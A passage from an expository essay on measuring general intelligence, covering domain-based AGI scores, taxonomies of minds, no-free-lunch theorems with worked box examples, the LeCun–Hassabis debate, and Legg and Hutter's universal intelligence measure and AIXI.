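| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

In August 2026, the project website by Hendrycks and colleagues still showed scores for only these two models, so the totals do not indicate how newer models would score.

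The total depends on the weights. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics together counted for half, GPT-5 would score 68. If long-term memory storage alone counted for half, it would score 32. With any weights, GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 because it does at least as well in every domain. A different choice of domains could change that ranking.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90% for speed and 0% for memory storage would still earn 9 points, although it may be wrong to call a system that retains nothing generally intelligent. Multiplying the scores instead of adding them would meet this objection, but both models would then score 0, hiding the progress between them. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes another way to combine the scores. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that the total can hide a crucial weakness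 and recommend reporting the whole profile.

Researchers also choose which domains to include. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory domains, including smell and touch, that appear in the psychologist Kevin McGrew's list of human abilities. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) takes only five domains from the same theory and adds a sensorimotor one.

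Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, follow up the Levels of AGI with a different set of ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition. They would test each faculty separately and compare the system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. This makes some tests easier to pass, since a program that writes code as well as the median programmer would beat nearly everyone in such a sample. They leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues give it a tenth of the total score. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* charts only hypothetical systems, because good tests don't yet exist for several of the faculties.

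### Five minds in a grid

The grid classifies five different minds by origin, substrate and capability. The language-model agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out multi-step tasks.

| Mind | Origin | Substrate and body | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octopus | Evolved | One body, with most of its neurons in its arms | Below people at planning, above them at controlling eight arms |
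| Uploaded person | Copied from an evolved mind | One or more robotic or simulated bodies | Equal to the original, or a speed superintelligence if it runs fast enough |
| Company | Designed by its founders and shaped by competition | A mindplex with changing staff and machines | Above any one person at building aircraft, but slower to answer a question |
| Current language-model agent | Designed, selected in training and partly copied from human writing | Computers in data centres and a changing set of tools | Above most people at some tasks and below them at others |
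| AIXI | None of the four, since it exists only as a definition | None, since no program can run it | The best possible average under its own universal prior |

Only the octopus has a simple origin, but it is harder to place by capability. Its skill with its arms makes the label "hypohuman" misleading, and it would score close to zero on the ten domains because many of the tests require language and none measures touch. Adding a sensorimotor domain would raise its score without any change in its intelligence.

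An accurate upload has no exact place on Hall's scale. "Parahuman" comes closest, but the upload's abilities are identical to a human's. The upload could also go from one body to several in an afternoon, which would change its class in Goertzel's taxonomy without changing its memories or character.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that philosophers have treated groups such as corporate boards as agents. A company is a collection of minds, but no existing company is a collective superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, which requires one to far outperform every present system. A company's capability also depends on where one draws its boundary, since without its contractors it may be unable to provide most of what it sells.

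The language-model agent falls into the most classes. It is designed, selected and copied, and it could be non-embodied or flexibly embodied depending on whether its tools count as a body. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system together with its built-in tools. They accept that this is like concluding that a calculator makes people more intelligent.

AIXI doesn't fit these taxonomies because origin and substrate apply to things that exist somewhere, and AIXI doesn't exist anywhere. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use it as a theoretical standard of generality, but it has no autonomy or efficacy to grade. A classification of every possible mind must therefore either add a class for minds that nothing can run or cover only minds that could exist.

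### Useful classes and natural kinds

A natural kind is a group that exists regardless of anyone's purposes, such as gold atoms. Most of the classes above are not natural kinds, because they depend on human percentiles, round numbers or the interests of regulators. But they can still be useful. Gardeners need the word "weed", although it only means a plant that somebody doesn't want. Burnell and colleagues similarly defend their scheme as a practical framework for testing, not the definitive account of cognition.

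This defence is sound as long as people use each class for the purpose it serves. A grade for autonomy can help a regulator decide how closely to monitor a system, but it is not evidence of whether the system has experiences or how it would behave with different tools.

Reynolds's proposal could strengthen the case that general intelligence is a natural kind. The philosopher Richard Boyd developed an account of biological species that defines a kind as a cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together. Reynolds treats general intelligence as a cluster of abilities plus the mechanisms that keep them working together when conditions change. Researchers could test whether a system's abilities hold together by disturbing the system. If a language model seems to remember a project only because someone pastes its old notes into each new conversation, removing the notes will remove that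 ability and perhaps others that relied on it. Abilities might hold together in animals but not in present machines. The term "general intelligence" would then refer to a natural kind in animals but only to a list of test results in machines.

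## No-free-lunch theorems and general intelligence

Every test of general intelligence uses a particular list of tasks, and a different list might produce a different winner. Averaging performance over every possible problem would avoid the need to choose a list, but the no-free-lunch theorems show that all methods perform equally well on such an average. Some people conclude from this that there can be no general intelligence.

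### Searching three boxes

Wolpert and Macready proved the best-known version, which is about search, in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). A problem is a function that assigns a value to each of a finite number of points. A search method tests one point at a time and can use the values found so far to choose the next.

Suppose each of three boxes, a, b and c, is either empty (0) or contains a prize (1). There are 2³ = 8 possible arrangements. Method A opens a and then b. Method B opens c first, then opens a if c had a prize and b if it didn't.

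| Contents of a, b, c | Method A sees | Method B sees |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 001 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 010 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 011 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 100 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 101 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 110 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 111 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Both methods find a prize in six of the eight arrangements, and so does any other method that opens two different boxes. The first box it opens has a prize in four arrangements. In the other four, the first box is empty, so the method always opens the same second box, which has a prize in two of them, making six in total. A method that chooses at random is a mixture of non-random methods, so it also averages six.

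Each of the four possible results (0, 0; 0, 1; 1, 0; and 1, 1) appears exactly twice in each column. Wolpert and Macready's theorem generalises this. For any two methods A and B, any number of tests m and any sequence of values v,

Σ P(v | f, m, A) = Σ P(v | f, m, B)

where both sums run over every function f, and P is the probability that the method sees the sequence v in its first m tests. To prove it, suppose there are n points and k possible values, which makes kⁿ functions. Each test rules out all but 1/k of the remaining functions, and among those that remain, every value is still equally common at every untested point. A method that makes no random choices therefore sees v for exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions. Any score based only on the values seen has the same average for all methods, so a method that always moves downhill finds the highest point as quickly, on average, as one that climbs.

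The theorem counts only tests of new points. A method that opened the same box twice would find a prize in only four of the eight arrangements. The theorem also leaves out the time a method takes to choose its next point.

### Learning from examples

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a similar result for learning. Suppose a learner sees what is in boxes a and b and has to guess what is in c. Whatever it sees, two arrangements fit, one with a prize in c and one without, so every learner is right half the time on average.

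*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a no-free-lunch theorem for any number of labels. If all functions count equally and there are L possible labels, every learner's average error on new items is (L − 1)/L, which is ½ for two labels and 9/10 for ten. The examples then contain no information about any other item, so after 1,000 years of blue skies, the sky is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

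The result applies even to cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between learning methods by testing them on examples held back from training. Wolpert compares it with "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the method that does worst on those examples. Each procedure does better than the other on the same number of functions.

This holds if each answer is either right or wrong. Wolpert found that with other scores, such as squared error, some methods are better on average. For example, if the labels are 0, 1 and 2, always guessing 1 gives an average squared error of 2/3, while always guessing 0 gives 5/3. The theorem also leaves out items the learner has already seen. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert compares this restriction to counting only new points in a search.

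### Agents

The same reasoning works for agents. Suppose a thermostat acts twice, choosing "on" or "off" each time, and its owner gives it a reward of 0 or 1 after each action. A deterministic environment specifies a reward for each of the two possible first actions and each of the four possible pairs of actions, so there are 2⁶ = 64 environments. Any policy receives one of the first two rewards and one of the other four. Each is 1 in half the environments, so every policy averages a total reward of 1, even if its second action depends on its first reward.

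If every percept sequence is equally likely whatever the agent does, the expected reward at each step is the simple average of the possible rewards, so all policies have the same value.

In 2009, Bill Hibbard proved a related result in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*. His environments are machines with a fixed number of states, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the next state, the observation and the reward. He includes only machines that can never return to an earlier state, and gives equal weight to all those with the same number of states. Every agent then gets the same intelligence score, the average of the possible rewards.

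The proof in an earlier paper, *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008), starts with any machine and changes only the reward for one action in one state. An agent behaves identically in the old and new machines until it reaches that state, which it can do only once. So for every machine that gives a reward of 1 at that point, there is another that gives 0, and the agent is equally likely to reach that point in both.

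The result can fail if states repeat. Suppose a machine has only one state and two buttons, each of which always pays 1 or always pays 0, so there are four possible machines. Over ten presses, an agent that always presses the first button earns 5 on average. An agent that switches to the second button if the first pays nothing earns 10, 10, 9 or 0, an average of 7.25. The result therefore depends on which machines get equal weights, and it holds for Hibbard's set but not for this one.

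Hibbard argues that our universe never repeats a state, because some irreversible process is always happening somewhere. He notes that people can still learn because they recognise situations similar to earlier ones. He concludes that a useful measure of intelligence must weight environments so that the past helps predict the future. He suggests writing the environments as short programs that work with numbers, since such programs often respond to similar actions in similar ways.

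### Does this rule out general intelligence?

*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a forum post, raises the theorems as a reason to doubt that any computable intelligence can do well in every environment. A stronger argument would go like this:

1. A general intelligence would do better than other systems over all possible problems.
2. Averaged over all possible problems, every system does equally well.
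3. Therefore, there can be no general intelligence.

The second step is true if all problems are weighted equally, so the argument works only if the first step uses the same weighting. Equal weighting is a very strong assumption, though it may look like a neutral choice for someone who knows nothing about the world. If each day's sky could be blue or green, equal weighting gives 100 blue days in a row a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰. Anyone who accepts it must be certain in advance that past observations will never help predict new ones. A system that does no better than guessing under this assumption may still be general in the ordinary sense.

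Another argument doesn't need equal weights. For any deterministic agent that a program can run, some environment runs the same program to predict each action and rewards only the other actions. The agent earns nothing there, while a simpler agent might do very well. So no such agent does well in every environment. But a person can be versatile even if someone could design a game they would always lose.

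Wolpert and Macready agree that real problems are not all equally likely, but they argue that this isn't enough to justify any particular method, because the problems might have a structure that suits a different one. All methods are equal again when averaged over every possible way of weighting the problems. A method's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the actual weights. With the three boxes, methods A and B both fail if all the boxes are empty. A also fails if only c has a prize, and B also fails if only a has one, so B is better exactly when "only c" is more likely than "only a".

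The no-free-lunch theorems raise a version of David Hume's problem of how to justify learning from experience without assuming that the future will resemble the past. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to prove in advance that a system will do well, but a system can do well in our world without such a proof.

### When the theorem holds

Weighting every function equally is sufficient for the search theorem but not necessary. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley found a more general condition in 2001, which Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) explain in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*. When all the functions in a class are equally likely, all search methods perform equally, however they are scored, if and only if the class is *closed under permutation*. This means that rearranging any function's values among its points always produces a function in the class.

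The three arrangements with exactly one prize (100, 010 and 001) form a closed class, and any method that opens two boxes finds the prize in two of the three. The arrangements 000, 001, 011 and 111 do not form a closed class, because moving the prize in 001 can give 100, which is not among them. Opening c finds a prize in three of these four arrangements, while opening both a and b finds one in only two.

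A closed class must contain all or none of the arrangements with a given number of prizes. Three boxes can have 0, 1, 2 or 3 prizes, so 2⁴ = 16 of the 2⁸ = 256 classes are closed, counting the empty one. With four boxes, one class in 2,048 is closed, and with ten boxes, about one in 10³⁰⁵. Igel and Toussaint prove in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* that closed classes are generally a negligible fraction of the total.

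This fraction is weak evidence about real problems because it counts every class equally, much as the original theorem counts every function equally. Igel and Toussaint also make a more relevant argument, that the classes that matter in practice are unlikely to be closed. For example, neighbouring places on a map of hills usually have similar heights. A closed class containing this map would also contain every scrambled version of it, and nearly all of those would have peaks next to valleys.

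In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint show that all methods perform equally if and only if functions that are rearrangements of each other have the same weight, so the weights need not all be equal. For instance, if each box independently has a 10% chance of containing a prize, an arrangement with no prizes is much more likely than one with three, but every method that opens two boxes has a 19% chance of finding a prize. For functions of real numbers, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that such theorems hold only in a few extreme cases.

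### Giving simpler problems more weight

Lattimore and Hutter replace equal weights with a universal prior, which favours simpler functions, though what counts as simple depends partly on the reference machine. They first prove that some learner has an expected error below ½ if it has seen the labels of all but a fixed number of items and the total number of items is large enough. The function that labels everything 1 keeps at least a fixed weight however many items there are, so a learner gains by guessing 1 after seeing only 1s. The advantage may be tiny, and they call this result "extremely weak".

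Their second result is about a learner that always chooses the simplest function that fits the examples. Suppose the true function has a complexity of K bits, and the learner sees the labels of a small share θ of n items. If n is large and the items are simple to describe, the error on the rest is at most roughly

2K / (nθ)

With K = 500, a million items and a tenth of them labelled, this is about 1%. The examples need to be well spread. If four-digit binary numbers are labelled by their first digit and the learner sees only those that begin with 0, the simplest rule is "always 0", which is wrong for every number that begins with 1. Choosing examples at random usually avoids this problem. No program can carry out the method exactly, because it requires finding the shortest description of a function, but compression software can approximate it.

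The guarantees for search are much weaker. Everitt and colleagues prove that some search methods do better than others under simplicity weighting if the search space has enough points. But many simple functions are hard to search. Suppose one of a million boxes contains a prize. It takes about 20 bits to specify that box, while a typical arrangement of prizes takes about a million bits to describe. Functions with a single prize are therefore simple enough to get substantial weight, but opening an empty box gives no clue about which of the remaining boxes contains the prize. If every location is equally likely, any method has to open about 500,000 boxes on average.

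Because of these functions, the expected number of tests needed to find the highest value grows in proportion to the number of points. This holds for every search method, even one that no program could carry out. Everitt and colleagues warn against overstating this limit. For a search method with a 100-bit program, their proof guarantees only that the expected number of tests is at least about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the number of points. With a million points, that minimum is far less than one test, so some methods could still be enormously better than others. An agent faces the difficulties of both learning and search, because its actions affect what it observes.

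### Simplicity in real data

These results matter in practice only if real problems tend to be simple. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues tested this in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) by using neural networks to compress the labels in real data sets. One can store a trained network and the corrections to its predictions instead of every label. This saves no space if the labels are random. For most of the data tables they tried, and for two collections of labelled images, it took much less space than listing the labels.

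They also trained a small network designed for images on tables about subjects such as airline delays, turning each column into a pixel. Neighbouring pixels were unrelated, so the design should have been a handicap. The network still predicted well, and its bias toward simple functions was enough to explain nearly all of its success.

Language models showed a similar preference. Goldblum and colleagues gave GPT-3 sequences of whole numbers produced by short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, which comes from (2 + i) × i as i goes up from 0. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for it got longer. GPT-3 might have learned this preference from human writing, so the researchers also tested untrained GPT-2 models with random parameters. These models produced simple ten-digit binary sequences far more often than complicated ones.

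The no-free-lunch theorem still applies to learners that prefer simple functions. According to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the average error over all functions of seven yes-or-no inputs is exactly at chance level, but neural networks beat chance on the simpler functions. They must therefore do slightly worse than chance, on average, on the rest. This matters little if those functions hardly ever come up.

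People mostly collect data where they expect to find a pattern, so the data sets are not a random sample of the world's problems. Goldblum and colleagues' results therefore support a claim about the problems people work on, not about everything in nature. Goldblum and colleagues also note that transformers can't solve some simple problems, because they do only a limited amount of computation for each input.

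Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the theorems are no reason to think every kind of problem needs its own specially designed learner. They calculate that if one used 20,000 held-back examples to choose among 100 million learning methods, the chosen method's error rate on new data would very probably be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate on those examples. Averaged over all functions, this procedure, called cross-validation, is no better than choosing the method with the highest error on the held-back examples, because every candidate would do badly on most functions. But when some candidates do well on a problem, a single system can find and use them.

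### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, two leading AI researchers argued publicly about whether general intelligence exists, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that the term really means human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised: "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." One of his examples was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they can't remember enough possible lines of play.

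Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that the no-free-lunch theorem forces any finite system to specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he argued that, given enough time, memory and data, a general system could in theory learn anything computable, and that brains and AI foundation models are "approximate Turing Machines". He found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

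LeCun is right if "general" means general over all problems. Almost every rule for sorting pictures of 400 black and white dots into two groups takes about 10¹²⁰ bits to describe, and physics limits an object the size of a brain to about 10⁴² bits. But no computer of that size could store such a rule either, so this doesn't show that people are specialised compared with other possible minds. Chess doesn't show that human intelligence is narrow either, since someone can be good at a wide range of things without being the best at any of them.

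Hassabis's claim about Turing machines is too strong if he means learning, because being able to run any program doesn't mean a universal machine can find the right one from examples. For any program that always predicts the next digit of a sequence of 0s and 1s, there is a computable sequence in which every digit is the opposite of the program's prediction. The program gets every digit of that sequence wrong, however much time, memory and data it has.

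His examples of chess, science and aircraft are better evidence, because they support a claim about generality in our world. People succeed at many tasks that played no part in their evolution, which suggests that those tasks share some structure with the ones that did. However, developing the 747 took many people, with tools and written records. The forum post on the myth of general intelligence similarly argues that societies and people with computers are closer to general intelligence than individuals are.

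Fortune (2026) reported that in January both men said language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" it. Their dispute was not about whether the AI systems of the time had reached that level.

LeCun later suggested, according to The Decoder, that someone shows real intelligence by solving new problems without prior training. If all problems counted equally, no system could do this better than chance. A system can do better than chance in our world only if the new problems share something with what evolution, its designers or its earlier experience have built into it.

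## Universal intelligence as a ranking of agents

Legg and Hutter collected about 70 definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formula expresses each part of that sentence mathematically. It gives simpler environments more weight, so the no-free-lunch theorems do not apply to it, and agents can have different scores.

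### Building the formula

The goal is the hardest part to formalise, because a test for every kind of system can't assume that the agent understands instructions. Legg and Hutter therefore use a reward signal, much as dog trainers use treats. The environment determines what earns a reward, so the same signal can represent winning at chess or solving a puzzle.

An agent's ability in one environment is its expected total reward there, V. The "wide range of environments" consists of all computable environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1. The agent's universal intelligence, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is

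Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy, μ is an environment, K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits, and Σ adds up the results for every environment in the set.

The sum is finite because Legg and Hutter choose a reference machine on which no program is the beginning of another. For example, 0, 10 and 110 could be programs, but if 0 is a program, 01 can't be. If someone tosses a coin for each bit, the chance of producing a given program of n bits is 2^−n. These chances add up to at most 1 because no series of tosses can produce two programs. The weights therefore add up to at most 1, and since V is never more than 1, neither is Υ. Without this rule, there could be two programs of one bit with weights totalling 1, four of two bits also totalling 1, and so on without end.

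Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits.

| Environment | Weight | Agent A earns | Agent B earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| **Score** | | **0.525** | **0.5875** |

A does much better in the environment with the most weight, but B leads by enough in the other two to rank higher overall. If these were only the first three environments in an infinite list, the ranking could still change. The remaining environments could have a total weight of up to 1/8, so if A earned the maximum reward in all of them and B earned nothing, A would gain 0.125 on B, twice B's overall lead.

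The weights depend on how complex an environment is, not on how hard it is to do well there. Legg and Hutter imagine an intricate environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. It has little weight because its program is long. They weight by complexity because they want agents that use Occam's razor to score higher.

Legg and Hutter defend giving simpler environments more weight with an example. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Anyone who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, yes is the obvious answer, but this questioner shoots anyone who gives it at that point. Someone who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still consider yes the intelligent answer, because it was the most likely to succeed on the evidence. The version of the game without the shooting has a shorter program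 and so more weight, so saying yes usually raises an agent's score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without that appeal, the weights 2^−K are only one choice among many.

### The 2007 ranking

Legg and Hutter tested the formula by asking whether it puts simple agents in a sensible order.

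| Agent | How it acts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Chooses every action by chance | Even the simplest patterns |
| Specialised | Plays chess, like Deep Blue | Almost everything except chess |
| Basic learner | Usually takes the action that has paid best after the latest observation, but acts at random 10% of the time | Patterns that depend on earlier steps |
| Learner with more memory | Does the same, but takes the last two steps into account | Rewards that require a short-term sacrifice |
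| Forward-looking learner | Usually maximises its estimate of the next two rewards | Longer patterns and plans |

The random agent has the lowest score, apart from agents that try to do badly. Deep Blue also scores very low because chess is only one environment. If the rules of chess took 1,000 bits to describe, its weight would be 2^−1000, or about 10^−301, so perfect play would add almost nothing to the score. The basic learner ranks above both, since most environments have some simple pattern it can use.

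Two small games separate the three learners. In the first, the agent can go up or down and gets a reward only when its action differs from its previous one. The basic learner can't discover this because it doesn't connect an action with the one before, but the learner with more memory can. The rewards halve with each cycle, so slow learning greatly reduces an agent's total. An agent that misses the first three rewards loses seven-eighths of the possible total.

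The second game is set on a playground slide. In cycle k, resting at the bottom gives a reward of 2^−(k+4), climbing gives none, and sliding down gives 2^−k. An agent that always rests gets a total of 1/32 + 1/64 + … = 1/16. One that alternates between climbing and sliding gets 0 + 1/4 + 0 + 1/16 + … = 1/3. Both simpler learners prefer to rest because they consider only the next reward, while the forward-looking learner usually climbs.

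This order is plausible, but Legg and Hutter argue for it informally. The random agent would probably beat the basic learner at the first game, because it changes its action half the time, while the learner tends to repeat whatever was rewarded before. Legg and Hutter claim only that the learner does better in almost all environments, so one exception doesn't refute them. An agent with more memory has more statistics to collect, so it learns more slowly where only the latest observation matters. They concede that it is usually hard to tell which of two complex agents scores higher, and they don't know where people would rank. Human brains are specialised for information from human senses, so some learning algorithms might score higher than people.

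### Why AIXI comes top

AIXI, which updated its beliefs about the coins in the Two Coins Game, also plans ahead. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) writes AIXI's planning rule as an alternating chain of maxima and averages up to the end of the agent's lifetime. AIXI assumes it will choose the best action at each future step, and it averages over the percepts that might follow, using its weights for the environments.

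Suppose AIXI has two presses left and can press a red or a blue button. Red always gives a reward of 0.3. Blue always gives 0.5 in one environment and nothing in another, and the two environments have equal weight. For a single press, red is better, at 0.3 against an average of 0.25. Pressing red twice earns 0.6. If AIXI tries blue first, it earns 0.25 on average and learns which environment it is in. It then presses blue again for 0.5 or switches to red for 0.3, which averages 0.4. The total is 0.65, so AIXI tries blue. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues point out in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that AIXI needs no separate bonus for curiosity. It explores when the information is likely to increase its total reward and stops when it knows enough.

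AIXI has the highest possible Υ because it is defined as the agent that maximises expected reward in an environment picked at random with the weights used in Υ. An agent's Υ is its weighted average reward over all environments, which equals this expected reward. Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an earlier ordering of agents that Hutter had built to match AIXI, so AIXI's first place is not independent evidence that the formula measures intelligence.

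AIXI does not earn the most reward in every environment. Where the blue button never pays, it earns 0.3 in total, while an agent that always presses red earns 0.6. AIXI may also never learn to act optimally. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that researchers once conjectured that it would almost surely do so in any computable environment, but that some universal priors prevent this. One remedy is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one.

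No program can run AIXI, the top agent in the ranking, but programs can get arbitrarily close to its score. Only finitely many histories are possible in the first million steps, so a program could store AIXI's action for each one in a lookup table. That program would expect the same reward as AIXI during those steps, and a table covering enough steps would leave almost no reward for later. Nobody can calculate all the entries, but some program contains them. Legg and Hutter wonder whether a new kind of no-free-lunch theorem could limit the scores of computable agents. Because of these lookup tables, no single limit below AIXI's score could apply to all programs, although programs of any fixed length do have a highest score.

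### Time, memory and energy

An agent's speed does not affect its Υ score, so AIXI can consider every computable environment before each action without lowering its score. The AI researcher Pei Wang considers limited resources essential to intelligence. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes his definition of intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". By this definition, AIXI is not intelligent, because its computing resources are unlimited.

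Legg and Hutter reply that the definition should not include a resource limit. They argue that the limit is unnecessary if every real system has limited resources anyway, and wrong if a new kind of computer removed those limits, because it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller.

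The rat example is a good reason not to divide intelligence by brain size, but the reply's first point, that all systems have limits, is weaker. Some systems use what they have much better than others, and Υ doesn't measure that difference. Legg and Hutter agree that efficiency matters but treat it as a separate quantity.

*Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2010) proposes two variants that are closer to the intelligence of people and practical AI systems. The first, *pragmatic general intelligence*, lets the researcher choose the weights of environments and of the goals within them. In the toy case, weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 reverse the order of the agents, with A scoring 0.76 and B only 0.58. Choosing the weights helps someone who wants to know how agents would do in a particular setting, such as a hospital, and can say how common each task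 is there. It also lets someone who prefers A choose weights that favour A.

The second variant, *efficient pragmatic general intelligence*, divides the agent's success in each case by the resources it used. Suppose that, with the original weights, A uses 5 units of computation in each environment and B uses 10. A scores 0.105 and B about 0.059. But an agent that earns only 0.1 in each environment and uses half a unit scores 0.175, more than either. Division can therefore favour an agent that achieves very little, if it uses few enough resources. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), where Goertzel restates both definitions, mentions an alternative that treats low use of time, memory and energy as separate objectives. This avoids the problem but gives only a partial order, because a more capable agent that uses more energy ranks neither above nor below a less capable one that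 uses less.

Goertzel also defines *intellectual breadth*, which measures how evenly an agent's success is spread over different situations. If eight situations count equally, an agent that succeeds in only one has a breadth of 0 bits, and one that does equally well in all eight has 3 bits. An agent that does equally badly in all eight also has 3 bits, so breadth doesn't replace a measure of ability.

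*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) makes efficiency more practical to measure by replacing the sum over all environments with a weighted sum over a finite list of tasks. It scores an algorithm together with its hardware, so the same program can have different scores on different machines.

### Chollet's measure of learning

In "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill alone, because developers can produce skill at a task by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or practice. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Roughly, a system scores higher if the tasks it masters differ more from what it has met before, and lower if it needed more prior knowledge and experience to master them.

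Chollet would rate a program that learns an unfamiliar puzzle from 10 examples as more intelligent than one that needs 10,000 to reach the same standard, if both started with equally useful knowledge. Υ also favours fast learners, but only because slow ones lose rewards while they learn. It doesn't penalise built-in knowledge, so a program with stored solutions to the thousand simplest environments could score well on Υ. Chollet would give that program little credit for solving them.

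Chollet's measure is better than Υ for comparing learners, but worse for comparing what finished agents can do. Someone must still select the tasks and decide how much each is worth, and Chollet recommends tasks that people can do and prior knowledge that people share. Like Υ, his formula is incomputable, because it measures knowledge and difficulty by the lengths of shortest programs.

### Agents with other goals

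Critics can also object that Υ scores agents only on the reward they earn. A highly capable agent that doesn't care about reward might score no better than one that does nothing, and a capable agent that tries to avoid reward would score worse than one that acts at random. Υ therefore measures a combination of ability and willingness to pursue reward.

Legg and Hutter reply that an agent with no goal would have no observable intelligence, and that rewards can represent almost any goal. They admit that the framework is artificial, since people don't receive rewards from the universe but interpret their own situation, for example by feeling pain when they touch something hot. But if agents had complete control over their rewards, the perfect agent would give itself the maximum, much as a person might take drugs. They suggest that a more accurate model would add a separate goal system that evaluates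 the state of the world, but for simplicity they include this system in the environment.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the rewards in AIXI with a utility function, which gives a value to each complete history of actions and observations. The function must be continuous, meaning that events far enough in the future make little difference, or there may be no best policy. For example, suppose that pressing a button for the first time at step n is worth 1 − 1/n, and never pressing it is worth nothing. Pressing it one step later is always worth more, so no policy is best.

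This change addresses the complaint about reward but produces many rankings instead of one. An agent that is excellent at making paperclips may be poor at curing diseases, so agents must be scored separately for each utility function.

### An agent outside its world

An agent in this theory has no body, so nothing in its environment can change its policy. In a real robot, the processor can overheat, someone can rewrite the program, and other agents can examine the code.

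AIXI also cannot consider any world that contains it, because it considers only computable environments and is itself incomputable. If two copies of AIXI played a game against each other, neither could consider the true explanation of its opponent's moves.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, formalize common complaints of this kind and prove that the failures occur. They focus on a variant of AIXI that predicts both its own actions and its percepts, as if a single program produced them. This variant still fails as a model of an agent embedded in its environment, even though it treats its own behaviour as part of the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* offers a more promising extension. According to Genewein and colleagues, an embedded, multi-agent theory of this kind now lets an agent reason about worlds that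 contain other universal agents.

These failures affect AIXI as a model of real machines more than the ranking of simple agents, because the order of the three learners depends only on how they respond to signals. But an agent with a high Υ could fail quickly if its survival depends on protecting its own hardware.

### What the score can't measure

Since no program can compute K, nobody can calculate an agent's exact Υ. Legg and Hutter compare this to defining a random sequence as one with no regularities of any kind, which no finite set of tests can confirm. If mathematicians instead defined randomness by a fixed set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter conclude that researchers should keep the best definition and look for better tests. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness later estimated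 the score by running agents in randomly generated environments.

This defence is reasonable for a definition, and an incomputable score can still be used in proofs, such as the proof that AIXI ranks first. But a test with a finite number of environments can have the same weakness as the fixed tests of randomness, because an agent designed to pass it might do badly in every other environment.

Υ also doesn't measure understanding. In John Searle's "Chinese room", a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following written rules, and his replies seem fluent. Searle concludes that following a program is not enough for understanding. Legg and Hutter answer that if understanding improves performance in some computable environment, Υ includes its effects, and if it never affects performance, it has no practical importance. They take the same view of consciousness and of Block's lookup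 table.

This answer is consistent, but it limits what the ranking means. Someone who agrees with Block that the table is unintelligent can accept every score but hold that Υ measures effectiveness rather than intelligence. An agent's rank is also no evidence of whether it has experiences.

### The theory and present AI systems

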